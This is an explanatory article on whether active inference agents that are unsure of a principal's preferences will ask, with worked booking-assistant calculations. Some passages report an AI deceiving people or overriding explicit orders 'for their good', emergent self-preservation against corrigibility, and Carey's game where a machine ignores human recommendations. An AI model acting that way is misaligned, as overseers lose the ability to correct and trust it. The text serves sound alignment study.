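# Why an active inference agent that is uncertain about human preferences might ask, and when it would not

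## Active inference agents and the claim that they will ask

Active inference is a theory of how an agent, living or artificial, forms beliefs and chooses actions under uncertainty. It began in the mid-2000s as an account of the brain, chiefly in the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and engineers have since tried it in robotics, game-playing programs and dialogue systems. An active inference agent gives each possible action a single score. The score improves when the agent expects the action to lead to outcomes it favours, and also when it expects to learn something from the action.

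Several researchers have drawn a hopeful conclusion from this. If such an agent acts for a person, called the *principal*, and does not know what the principal wants, then finding out already counts in the agent's score, and the obvious way to find out is to ask. A *query* is an action taken to get an answer from the principal about what the principal wants. Their claim is that uncertainty about the principal's preferences produces queries, but whether it does depends on how the score works.

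### The parts of the agent

Suppose a program books flights for a principal who cares about either leaving early or paying little, and the program does not know which. Its *generative model* is its probabilistic account of how hidden facts produce what it observes. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write this as $P(o,s) = P(o|s)\,P(s)$. Here $s$ is the hidden facts, such as which of the two the principal cares about, and $o$ is an observation, such as a reply. $P(s)$ is what the program believes about the facts before the observation, and $P(o|s)$ is how likely each observation would be if the facts were $s$.

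When an observation arrives, the agent uses Bayes' rule to infer what probably caused it. An annoyed reply to a cheap midnight booking shifts its belief towards "early". The exact calculation is infeasible in models of realistic size, so the agent uses an approximate belief, $Q(s)$, which it finds by minimising *variational free energy*, an upper bound on the negative log probability of what it has observed.

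The agent's goals are expressed as a second probability distribution, its *prior preferences*, written $\tilde P(o)$, which gives higher probability to observations the agent wants more. For the booking program, a message of thanks might have a high probability and a cancelled ticket a very low one. Sajid and colleagues make each outcome's probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, so the log probability behaves like a reward, up to a constant. But an agent that matches a distribution aims to meet outcomes in proportion to their preferred probabilities, whereas a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time with the best outcome.

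"Preferences" now has two meanings. The agent's prior preferences are part of the agent itself, while the principal's preferences are among the hidden facts $s$. An agent can therefore have definite prior preferences and still have no idea what its principal wants. The formalism does not make the agent's preferences follow the principal's, so a designer has to build that link.

### Expected free energy

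The score that the agent minimises is *expected free energy*. Its most common form, as given by Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, is

$$G(a) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o|a)}\big[\ln \tilde P(o)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o|a)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,Q(s|o,a)\,\|\,Q(s|a)\,]\big]}_{\text{epistemic value}}$$

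The letter $a$ stands for an action or a sequence of actions, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the agent's predictions. $Q(o|a)$ is the agent's forecast of what it will observe after acting. $Q(s|a)$ is its belief about the hidden facts before the observation, and $Q(s|o,a)$ is its belief about them afterwards. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are the same.

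*Pragmatic value* is therefore the expected log probability of the action's outcomes under the prior preferences. *Epistemic value*, or expected information gain, is how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs. Both terms have a minus sign in the score, so a lower score means a better action. In the usual set-up, the agent is more likely to pick actions with lower scores, so the best action is the most likely choice but not a certain one.

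Both terms are measured in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, so the formula can add them directly. Reinforcement learning, the mainstream method of training agents on reward, often needs a hand-tuned weight to balance reward against exploration. Sajid and colleagues consider it an advantage that active inference doesn't need this weight, though they concede that the precision of the agent's priors plays a similar role. In practice, sharply peaked prior preferences can outweigh curiosity, and nearly flat ones can let it dominate. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025) note in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* that an agent with no goals is doing Bayesian experimental design, the statistical theory of choosing the most informative experiment.

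The same score has a second standard form:

$$G(a) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,Q(o|a)\,\|\,\tilde P(o)\,\big]}_{\text{risk}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s|a)}\big[H[P(o|s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

*Risk* is the distance between the observations the agent forecasts and those it prefers. $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and *ambiguity* is how unpredictable the observation would remain even to someone who knew the hidden facts. A principal who gives a different answer every day, though their preferences have not changed, creates high ambiguity.

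The two forms agree because epistemic value, the information an observation is expected to provide, equals the observation's total unpredictability minus its ambiguity. Substituting that difference into the first formula combines total unpredictability with the pragmatic term to give risk, and leaves ambiguity as a separate term. The two forms match exactly when the agent updates its beliefs exactly, and approximately otherwise.

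An action can have low ambiguity without being informative. Asking "early or cheap?" is a good query because the program cannot predict the reply, but the principal's preference nearly determines it. Looking at a blank screen also has low ambiguity, but the program learns nothing from it. In the second form, this difference appears in the risk term, which falls as the forecast spreads over more of the observations the agent would accept.

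### Where the curiosity comes from

The epistemic term dates from *Active inference and epistemic value* (Friston, Rigoli and colleagues, 2015), which split the score into epistemic value and "extrinsic" value, another name for pragmatic value. Proponents have often presented the term as a consequence of deeper principles. In their account, an agent that minimises free energy now must, to be consistent, also minimise the free energy it expects later, and curiosity follows mathematically from that requirement.

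In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) showed that expected free energy does not follow directly from variational free energy. Variational free energy includes a penalty for moving beliefs away from where they started. Extending it to the future in the way they regard as natural keeps that penalty, so the resulting agent avoids information. Getting expected free energy requires subtracting an information-gain term, which needs its own justification. They propose an objective built on the divergence between predicted and desired futures, which preserves curiosity but has different foundations. Sajid and colleagues answer that they keep the information-gain term because active inference is about curious agents, and alternatives without the term describe agents that do not seek information.

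Expected free energy is a reasonable modelling choice, but a designer could choose a different objective. An agent that minimises expected free energy values information because the formula includes a term that rewards gaining it.

The formula works as intended in small grid worlds. Sajid and colleagues removed the reward from a modified version of FrozenLake, a simple grid world. The active inference agent kept exploring to improve its model, while a standard Q-learning agent, which learns only from reward, did not. A Bayesian reinforcement learning agent explored much as the active inference agent did. More recently, in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) found that planning with the full score outperformed versions without the information-seeking corrections in three grid worlds.

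The Bayesian learner's result is a reason not to treat curiosity as unique to active inference. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026), which applies active inference to question asking in the game of Twenty Questions, also concedes that reinforcement learning can include information bonuses and that the contrast between the two schools is not categorical. On that view, the contribution of active inference is a compact language for designing agents that gather information.

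### The claim, step by step

The argument that an active inference agent will ask its principal runs as follows.

1. The agent treats the principal's preferences as a hidden fact and is uncertain about them.
2. Its score favours actions that it expects to reduce uncertainty about hidden facts.
3. The principal's answers depend on the principal's preferences, so a query should reduce that uncertainty.
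4. Therefore the agent asks.

The first three steps show that a query has some epistemic value. That is not enough for the fourth, because the agent compares the query with everything else it could do, including booking the flight on a guess. Only a full calculation for a particular agent and a particular question can settle that comparison.

### Who has made the claim

The most explicit published statement is in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak et al., 2024), a research roadmap co-written by Friston. In active inference, an agent's model of the world also encodes how it would like the world to be. Da Costa and colleagues therefore propose that a machine could align itself with a person by inferring that person's model and acting to fulfil it. They define a person's well-being as the log evidence for the person's own model, or roughly how well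 life is going by that person's expectations.

They expect such agents to be cautious. The risk term steers the agent away from outcomes that are improbable under its preferences, and the ambiguity term, they argue, makes it gather information first when the situation is new. Their example is an assistant that begins by asking clarifying questions about a user's request. They describe an "empathetic" agent, meaning one that models other agents' mental states, as "naturally curious about other agents", and list asking questions among the ways it could reduce its uncertainty. They also say their work differs from earlier models of theory of mind in its emphasis on actions that gather information about other agents' preferences.

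This comes close to the full chain, but it is not a derivation. Da Costa and colleagues call their treatment of alignment conceptual and say that agents able to learn other agents' differently structured models remain to be developed. The mathematics also has a gap. Their version of expected free energy places preferences on hidden states instead of observations, a variant that de Vries and colleagues treat as a distinct cost function. In that variant, the observation appears only in the ambiguity term, where a clear answer from the principal and the blank screen score equally well because they are equally predictable. Over a single step the two tie, provided that neither changes the hidden facts. To favour the query, the agent has to plan further ahead and allow for acting on what it learns, or use the form with preferences over observations.

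Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a curious agent could use a good model of other people to compete with or deceive them as well as to help them, and that even a benevolent agent might deceive someone for that person's own good. Their agent might also override an explicit order if it judged that the person would be better off, so it could apparently ask what someone wants and still not defer to the answer. They suggest limiting what such agents can do until the agents understand people well enough.

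*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes agents built from large language models that hold their beliefs and preferences as sentences. Wen argues that the drive to minimise surprise promotes corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction from people, but an agent can accept correction without seeking it. In Wen's design, preferences pass down a hierarchy with human values at the outermost layer, and each preference has a degree of confidence attached. The agent therefore mostly receives its principal's wishes and has less reason to ask about them. Wen also expects tendencies towards self-preservation to emerge under evolutionary pressure, and these could work against corrigibility. The paper proposes measuring how agents respond to human feedback in the middle of a task, but it reports no experiments and describes its predictions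 as hypothetical.

The idea also appears in research on human–computer interaction. In *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) describe a system that is uncertain about its user's goals and preferences, and call reducing that uncertainty a key goal of interaction. Curiosity would lead the system to try out settings, degrees of autonomy and interpretations of its sensors, which the user would experience as a proactive offer of personalised ways to interact. The system would therefore learn as much by trying things as by asking. This paper is also theoretical and includes no implementations.

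*Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the nearest formal treatment, a working dialogue system called PUMA. PUMA chooses what to do next in a counselling conversation by minimising expected free energy over a belief about the user. Its equations include a hidden user state, a model of how that state produces utterances, and a term for the uncertainty expected to remain after the next reply. But the hidden state is the user's changing condition, such as anxiety or readiness to act, and the preferred outcomes are the system's own. PUMA therefore does not model an agent that is unsure what its principal wants it to do.

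Nobody appears to have derived the conclusion formally for that case. A derivation would have to include the principal's preferences in the generative model and specify the probability of each answer given those preferences, the agent's other options, and how the agent's own prior preferences depend on the principal's. It would then have to show that asking gets the lowest score.

An active inference agent might not ask what its principal wants, or might ask and still not act accordingly, for several reasons. It may be confident about the principal's preferences, rightly or wrongly, and so have no reason to ask. Its assumptions about how preferences produce answers may be false. An answer may be informative but irrelevant to any decision, or the drawbacks of asking may outweigh the answer's value. Another source, such as the principal's past behaviour, may supply the same information more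 easily. The agent may be able to influence the answers it gets. It may also learn exactly what the principal wants while its own prior preferences favour different outcomes.

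## How a question to the principal is scored

Suppose an assistant has to book an appointment for its principal, and a morning slot and an evening slot are free. The assistant gives each a 0.5 chance of being the one the principal wants. It can ask, or book a slot and see how the principal reacts. The better choice depends on the downsides of each option and on how the designer represented the principal's preferences in the assistant's generative model.

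Epistemic value is the *mutual information* between the next observation and whatever the agent is uncertain about, as van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues (2022), in *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models*, note for expected free energy in general. If $s$ is what the principal wants and $o$ is the answer, then the epistemic value of a query is

$$I(s;o) = H[Q(o)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}\big[H[P(o|s)]\big]$$

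This is the answer's total unpredictability minus its ambiguity, as before. The probabilities $P(o|s)$ are the agent's *answer model*, its assumption about how likely each answer is given what the principal prefers.

This quantity can easily be zero. If the model contains no variable for what the principal wants, the agent has no belief about it for an answer to change. If the agent is already certain, an answer can't change its belief. And if the answer model gives each reply the same probability whatever the principal wants, the agent expects to learn nothing from asking.

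Suppose the assistant assumes that answers are right 90% of the time. If it gives the two slots even odds, an answer yields 0.368 nats. Removing all doubt would yield $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. If the assistant were already 95% sure of the morning, the same question would yield only 0.080 nats.

A system can track a person closely and still leave their preferences out of the part of its model used to calculate epistemic value. Luo and colleagues' counselling system PUMA stores lasting preferences outside the hidden state, in a long-term memory that it searches when composing a reply. PUMA can therefore look up a preference that the user has mentioned, but discovering an unmentioned one adds no epistemic value unless the answer also reveals something about the user's condition.

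### Preferences as a hidden state

The most direct choice is to make "wants the morning" and "wants the evening" two values of a hidden state. Murray-Smith and colleagues do this for an interface that infers its user's intentions and goals along with other hidden states. The epistemic term in the score given earlier then needs no change to cover the principal's preferences. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, call this information about states *salience*.

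Hidden states can change over time, which suits wishes that vary between occasions and gives the agent a reason to ask again. After hearing "morning", the assistant is 90% sure. If it repeated the question at once, and the principal's slips were independent of each other, the second answer would be worth 0.146 nats. If a month passes instead, and the model allows a 20% chance that the principal's wishes have switched, the assistant's confidence falls to 74% and a question is worth 0.292 nats. How often the agent asks again therefore depends on how often the designer assumed people's wishes change.

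Without the state term, the score counts only the downside of asking a question. The agent would still learn from an answer that the principal volunteered, because the score doesn't affect how it updates its beliefs. But over a single step, it would have no reason to seek an answer. Van de Laar and colleagues describe such agents, which plan with an alternative objective, the Bethe free energy, and do not actively seek informative states.

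Designers sometimes have good reasons to leave the term out. *Scaling active inference* (2019) omits it because the agents in its experiments observe the whole state of their environment, so they have no hidden states to learn about. An engineer who reused that score for an assistant, with the principal's wishes as a hidden state, would be leaving out the term that rewards learning about those wishes.

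### Preferences as a fixed parameter

Other preferences are standing facts about a person. The principal may simply be a morning person, and the designer can represent this as an unknown *parameter* of the model, written $\theta$, which stays the same from one appointment to the next. The score then needs a second information term. In the one-step form that Friston and colleagues give, with the notation adapted, it is

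$$\text{gain about parameters} = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q(\theta|s,o,a)\,\|\,Q(\theta|s,a)]\big]$$

This is what the observation would add to the agent's knowledge of $\theta$ if the agent already knew the state, so the gains about states and parameters do not count the same information twice. The literature usually calls it *novelty*. *pymdp* (2022), the paper on a Python library for building these agents, connects it with "active learning" and "model exploration".

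Mathematically, a fixed parameter is a hidden state that never changes. If the principal's answer depended on a fixed taste instead of a passing wish, the question would still be worth 0.368 nats, but that value would appear in the score's parameter term. An agent whose score contains only the state term would gain nothing from asking about a taste that the designer had stored as a parameter. The designer could easily miss this, because the agent would still hold an uncertain belief about the taste and revise it when evidence arrived.

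The information expected from each question about a fixed parameter also falls quickly. Suppose the assistant doesn't know how often a morning appointment suits the principal, and starts with every frequency from 0 to 1 equally likely. After each morning appointment it can ask whether the time was convenient. The first yes or no is expected to provide 0.193 nats of information and the second 0.137. The third is expected to provide 0.104 if the first two agreed and 0.110 if they differed, and the fourth at most 0.090. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1, the assistant asks three times and stops, still knowing rather little. After two yeses and a no, for example, its estimate of the frequency is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

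Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, analyse the same effect in agents that learn how their environment responds to their actions. The information gain about parameters shrinks as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of observations, while the error that matters for choosing well shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. They prove that a greedy agent that gives this gain a fixed weight can stop taking the best action, with a probability that does not fade as it runs for longer. They fix this by using the square root of the gain, suitably scaled. An agent learning a person's fixed tastes from repeated answers faces the same mismatch between the two rates, although the agents in the paper don't question anyone.

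The assistant may also be wrong about what kind of thing the principal cares about. Perhaps the time of day doesn't matter and the principal wants a particular doctor. Friston and colleagues therefore add another gain term, about the *structure* of the model, which favours observations that separate rival models. They test it on a puzzle with three coloured balls, in which the agent knows how the game works but not which rule makes a choice correct. It can see a ball's colour only by looking at that ball, so it has to plan where to look to eliminate candidate rules. Without this term, an assistant could ask good questions about the time of day but never have a reason to check whether the time of day matters to the principal.

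### Preferences as the agent's own goals

The designer could instead make the agent uncertain about its own prior preferences and let it learn them. The advantage is that the agent would automatically pursue whatever preferences it learned. When the principal's wishes are stored as a state or a parameter, the agent learns a fact and still needs a reason to act on it.

It is difficult to decide what counts as evidence of a preference. Sajid and colleagues gave agents no preset preferences and let them learn some from the outcomes they met in their FrozenLake grid world, where an agent has to reach a frisbee without falling into a hole. The agents came to prefer whichever outcome they kept meeting, the hole or the frisbee. An agent that also learned its observation model explored for a while, but after five trials it went straight to the hole. Sajid and colleagues do not regard this as a malfunction,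 because in active inference an agent succeeds if it settles into a consistent way of behaving.

An appointment assistant built like this would serve its principal poorly. If its first few bookings happened to be in the evening, it could come to prefer evening bookings without ever consulting the principal. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the assistant learn its prior preferences from the principal's answers, not from its own booking history.

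The score would also have to reward learning about preferences. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) gives a version of expected free energy with one information term for how states produce observations and another for how actions change states, but none for the preference distribution. Under that formula, an agent could be entirely unsure of its goals and still gain nothing from learning them. In the standard formulation, as Kandemir and Çelikok describe it, the preferences are fixed and inference never updates them, so the agent cannot learn about them at all.

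### Wanting the principal to be satisfied

Suppose the designer makes the principal's wishes a hidden state and includes the right information term, but leaves the assistant's prior preferences flat, so that it has no preference among observations. Its score then contains only information gain, a special case that *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) describes. The assistant will find out which slot the principal wants, but will have no reason to act on what it learned. At the next appointment, if the principal's wishes are the same, neither slot offers any information or advantage, so the assistant picks one at random and is wrong half the time.

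In Sajid and colleagues' FrozenLake results, the active inference agent averaged 99.9 points out of 100 when it had prior preferences for reaching the frisbee and 50.0 when it had none. Without preferences, its behaviour still made sense as a way to learn the layout. The hole and the frisbee occupied the only two possible locations, so falling into the hole revealed the frisbee's position just as well as reaching it did. Once the agent knew the layout, its behaviour no longer had a purpose.

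The assistant therefore also needs a prior preference for the principal being satisfied. The designer can write it as an exponentiated reward, $\tilde P \propto \exp(R)$, the form used in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026). If the reward for an annoyed reaction is $c$ lower than for a pleased one, the assistant's prior preferences make the pleased reaction $e^c$ times as probable as the annoyed one, or about 7.4 times when $c = 2$.

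Learning about the principal doesn't change this preference, but it does change the assistant's forecast of how the principal will react to a booking. In the generative model, the principal is pleased when the booking matches the hidden state and annoyed when it doesn't. While the assistant is uncertain, each booking has an even chance of annoying the principal. Once it knows that the principal wants the morning, it expects a morning booking to please, and the pragmatic term makes it choose the morning.

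The agent's preference is still for signs of satisfaction. The agent can observe the principal's pleased reaction, but the actual satisfaction behind it is hidden. This difference matters if the agent can influence the reaction directly.

### The scores

A wrong booking carries a penalty of $c$ and a question carries a penalty of $k = 0.1$, both in nats. The reaction to a booking shows for certain whether it was right, while an answer to a question is right 90% of the time. Each action's score is its negative expected free energy, so higher is better. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), which uses active inference to simulate how a person reads a chart, scores actions in the same way, as expected preference value plus expected information gain, minus a penalty for effort.

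The assistant starts with 0.693 nats of uncertainty. An answer would leave it 90% sure, with 0.325 nats of uncertainty, so asking removes 0.368 nats. Booking and seeing the reaction removes all 0.693 nats, but a guess is wrong half the time, so its expected cost is $c/2$.

$$\text{Ask: } 0.368 - 0.1 = 0.268 \qquad\qquad \text{Book: } 0.693 - \frac{c}{2}$$

The constant that makes the preferred probabilities add up to one lowers both scores equally, so it does not affect the comparison. The table also includes waiting, which has no penalty and reveals nothing, and booking without seeing the reaction, which still incurs the penalty $c$ if the booking is wrong.

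| Action | Information | Expected cost | Score, $c=0.5$ | Score, $c=0.85$ | Score, $c=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.368 | 0.1 | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.268 |
| Book, reaction seen | 0.693 | $c/2$ | 0.443 | 0.268 | −0.307 |
| Book, reaction not seen | 0 | $c/2$ | −0.250 | −0.425 | −1.000 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty $c$ for a wrong booking is 2, asking scores clearly higher than booking. If it is 0.5, the assistant books a slot at random to see what happens. The assistant's choice switches at $c = 0.85$, where its prior preferences make a pleased reaction about 2.3 times as probable as an annoyed one.

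Asking scores better than waiting because the information is worth more than the question costs. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* gives a general stopping rule for agents whose preferences are flat over the possible answers, under which a question is worthwhile exactly when its expected information gain exceeds its weighted cost. All else equal, the assistant would stop asking if a question cost more than 0.368.

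The assistant may not ask even when asking has the best score, because the best score only makes an action the most likely choice. Suppose it draws its action with probabilities proportional to $\exp(-G)$, as many implementations do. At $c = 2$, each of the two possible bookings, one per slot, has a score of −0.307. If we ignore waiting, the assistant asks 47% of the time and books on a guess the other 53%. If the designer multiplies all the scores by four before the draw, which makes the assistant more decisive, it asks 83% of the time.

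These scores cover only one step. They omit the penalty for leaving the appointment unbooked after the assistant asks and the benefit of the better booking it could then make. A two-step calculation includes both.

### Trying something is also a way to learn

The assistant is as curious about its principal at $c = 0.5$ as at $c = 2$, and at $c = 0.5$ this curiosity is why it doesn't ask. Epistemic value measures how much an action is expected to reveal, regardless of how. Making a booking and observing the principal's reaction is an experiment on the principal, and here it is more informative than asking a question because the reaction is more reliable than the answer.

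These agents ordinarily learn by trying things. *BRAIN* (2026) applies active inference to managing mobile networks, where an agent divides resources among slices, which are virtual networks that share the same equipment. Its example of an action with high information gain is giving more resources to a slice the agent is uncertain about and seeing whether throughput improves. Experimenting is sensible here because a network has no preferences to ask about or violate.

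For the assistant, asking beats booking when

$$\frac{c}{2} - k > 0.325$$

The left side is the expected cost of a guess minus that of a question. The right side is how much more information a reaction gives than an answer. If answers were as reliable as reactions, the right side would be zero and the agent would switch between guessing and asking at $c = 0.2$, where the two have the same expected cost.

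Asking is the better choice here only because mistakes are harmful. If they were harmless, even a question with no drawbacks and a perfectly reliable answer would only tie with booking, because an answer can reveal at most everything the assistant doesn't know. An agent that books restaurant tables it can cancel for free would have little reason to ask, while one that buys non-refundable flights would have a strong reason, provided its prior preferences reflect the difference.

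### What a mistake costs in nats

That proviso is hard to meet because the harm of a wrong appointment has no natural measure in nats, so the designer has to choose a number. Kandemir and Çelikok describe the problem as an exchange rate between information and reward, set by the precision of the preferences, and point out that the core theory doesn't specify the rate.

In the appointment example, the assistant's choice depends on the scale of the costs. With $c = 0.5$ and $k = 0.1$, it prefers to guess. If both costs are tripled, a wrong booking is still five times as bad as a question, but asking now scores 0.068 and booking scores −0.057, so the assistant asks. Wei gives the general rule that multiplying the rewards by a factor $\lambda$ affects the agent's choices in the same way as dividing the weight on information gain by $\lambda$. In this example the assistant asks when $\lambda$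 is between about 2.2 and 3.7. Below that range it experiments on the principal, and above it the cost of the question exceeds the value of the information, so it waits.

Published simulations use very different scales. In FrozenLake, Sajid and colleagues set the preferences at 4 nats for the frisbee and −4 for the hole, which makes the frisbee about 3,000 times as probable as the hole under the agent's preferences. The chart-reading simulation in *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* assigns 12 to correct feedback and −80 to incorrect feedback. If the difference of 92 were the penalty for a wrong booking, a guess would score about −45, and the 0.693 nats of information would hardly affect the score. A large enough penalty for mistakes does stop the assistant from experimenting, but mainly because of the preferences the designer chose, with curiosity contributing very little.

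### When the reaction goes unseen

The case for trying depends on seeing the result. If the assistant books the appointment and never learns whether it suited the principal, booking yields no information. If the designer penalizes a wrong booking by $c$ whether or not the assistant sees the reaction, booking scores $-c/2$, which can't be higher than zero. Asking scores 0.268, so in this example it is the better choice whatever the value of $c$.

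Asking also scores higher if the assistant's prior preferences apply only to observations, but the reason is less reassuring. An annoyed reaction that the assistant never sees can't lower its score, so it is indifferent to wrong bookings it won't hear about. Booking scores zero, and asking scores higher only because an answer is the one remaining source of information.

A designer might try to fix the indifference by placing the preferences on hidden states, so that the assistant wants the booking to be right, not just to look right. Torresan and colleagues use preferences over states, but their agents observe their state directly. An assistant can't observe its principal's wishes directly. The state-based score described earlier credits the assistant for the 0.693 nats of uncertainty in its forecast of the hidden state, even if it never observes anything that resolves that uncertainty.

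An unseen booking then scores $0.693 - c/2$, the same as if the assistant had watched the reaction, and it beats asking when $c$ is below 0.85. Waiting scores 0.693 and beats asking at any $c$, because asking loses 0.325 nats for the ambiguity of the answer. To make a one-step agent account for unseen mistakes and still ask, the designer has to penalize the wrong state and keep the mutual information between the state and the answer as a separate term.

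## How an answer becomes evidence about preferences

The appointment assistant's score for asking was based on assuming that the principal answers correctly 90% of the time. A working assistant needs an answer model that covers many questions, including ones it has never asked. Designers therefore usually derive the answer probabilities from a rule about how people choose, rather than setting each one separately.

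### The noisily rational choice rule

The usual rule assumes that people tend to pick the option they value more, and that they slip more often when the options are close. Let $\theta$ stand for what the principal wants, and $u_\theta(x)$ for the value that a principal with those wants places on option $x$. The chance that the principal picks $x$ is

$$P(x|\theta) = \frac{e^{\beta u_\theta(x)}}{\sum_y e^{\beta u_\theta(y)}}$$

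where the sum runs over all the options on offer. The odds of picking an option rise exponentially with its value, at a rate set by $\beta$, the *rationality parameter*. At $\beta = 0$ the principal picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the principal always picks the best option. Researchers call this rule Boltzmann rationality or, for a choice between two options, the Bradley–Terry model.

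When two options differ in value by $\Delta$, a person picks the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$. If the right appointment is worth one unit more than the wrong one, the 90% figure corresponds to $\beta = 2.2$. This probability depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$, so a careful person with a mild preference can give the same pattern of answers as a careless person with a strong one.

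Suppose the assistant thinks two kinds of principal equally likely. One strongly prefers the morning, by 2 units, and the other slightly prefers the evening, by 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the principal who strongly prefers the morning would say "morning" with probability 0.881, and the one who slightly prefers the evening would say it with probability 0.378. If the answer is "morning", Bayes' rule gives

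$$P(\text{strong morning}\,|\,\text{"morning"}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.881}{0.5 \times 0.881 + 0.5 \times 0.378} = 0.70$$

If the answer is "evening", the assistant becomes 84% sure of the slight evening preference. This is stronger evidence than the answer "morning", because someone who strongly prefers the morning would rarely say "evening". With $\beta = 4$, the answer "morning" would raise the assistant's confidence in the strong morning preference to 89% instead of 70%.

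### How assumed reliability sets the value of asking

The table returns to even odds between morning and evening, a value difference of one unit and a penalty of 0.1 nats for asking.

| $\beta$ | Assumed chance of a right answer | Epistemic value | Score for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −0.100 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.030 | −0.070 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.328 | 0.228 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.603 | 0.503 |
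| ∞ | 100% | 0.693 | 0.593 |

A question is worth nothing if the assistant thinks answers are random, and most if it thinks they are exact. If it thinks answers are right less than about 72% of the time, asking scores below waiting, which scores zero, so it doesn't ask. If its designer had assumed 70%, the assistant would ask no questions even of a principal who is right 90% of the time, and so would never collect the answers that could show the assumption to be too low.

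When the penalty for a mistake is small, an assistant that underestimates its principal's reliability experiments by booking on a guess instead of asking. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong booking, an assistant that assumes 90% reliability asks, because asking scores 0.268 and booking on a guess scores 0.193. If it assumes 80%, asking scores only 0.093, so it books. Work on the off-switch game has found that a machine also has less reason to let people switch it off if it thinks they are less reliable.

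The choice rule also affects which questions are worth asking. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car learning how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. If the car assumed that its owner always answered correctly, it would ask whether 24.9 or 25.1 mph is better, because the reply would halve the range. But a person can't tell the two speeds apart, so the reply is close to random. The choice rule accounts for this by putting the chance of either answer close to 50% when the options differ very little in value.

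### When the agent trusts answers too much

Suppose the principal answers correctly 80% of the time, a wrong booking carries a penalty of 3, and the assistant always takes the action with the best score. If the assistant assumes the principal is 80% accurate, one answer leaves it 80% sure, and a second question is still worth asking. It keeps asking until one answer has been given two more times than the other, which takes about three questions on average, and then makes a booking that is wrong 6% of the time. If it assumes the principal is 99% accurate, it asks once, becomes 99% sure, and makes a booking that is wrong 20% of the time.

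Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove in general that a learner becomes more confident as its assumed $\beta$ rises. When a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true preferences falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. In their simulations, overestimating $\beta$ did much more damage than underestimating it, so they advise erring on the low side. This is good advice for interpreting answers an agent already has, but an agent that also decides whether to ask may never do so if its estimate is low.

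More questions would eventually correct random slips, but not errors that all point the same way. If the principal says "morning" out of politeness to the clinic, and the assistant assumes independent answers that are right 90% of the time, three such replies make it 99.9% sure that the principal prefers the morning. *AnyRank* (2026) gives a similar case from ranking robot controllers. A controller that scores 1 on 70% of trials and 0 otherwise beats a steady 0.85 in 70% of comparisons, although its average is lower. The Bradley–Terry model ranks it higher, and more data only increases the model's confidence in the wrong order.

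This false certainty matters especially for an agent driven by epistemic value, which measures uncertainty within the agent's own model. As the agent becomes more confident in a wrong conclusion, it expects to learn less from another question, just as it would if the conclusion were right. The structure term that Friston and colleagues add helps only if the candidates the agent compares include a better answer model.

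Researchers disagree about how wrong a model of human behaviour has to be before it does harm. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with systematic biases such as short-sighted planning. A learner that treated these people as merely noisy could end up with a worse estimate of their preferences than it had before seeing any behaviour. But a learner with the right model of the bias could learn more from biased people than from rational ones. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed 0.696 nats about what they wanted, while drivers who planned seven steps ahead revealed 0.004, because the far-sighted drivers behaved alike whatever they wanted. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to produce better estimates than assuming noise.

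*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, in learning from demonstrations, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward if an adversary places the model error exactly on the observed actions. It also proves that the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Many natural biases satisfied this condition in the paper's experiments, though the paper also gives a simple navigation problem that violates it. Improving the answer model should therefore usually help, but it is not guaranteed to help with a particular principal.

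### Carey's examples

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built small games in which a modelling error makes a machine ignore instructions. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows.

In the simplest game, the human's preferences depend on a number $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The machine can take a risky action, worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the human, or a safe one, worth 1. The human recommends an action and the machine decides. In 10% of cases a programmer's sign error makes the machine value the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. When the error coincides with $\theta = 1$, which happens 5% of the time, the human loses 50. This contributes −2.5 to the average result, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on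 average under any strategy.

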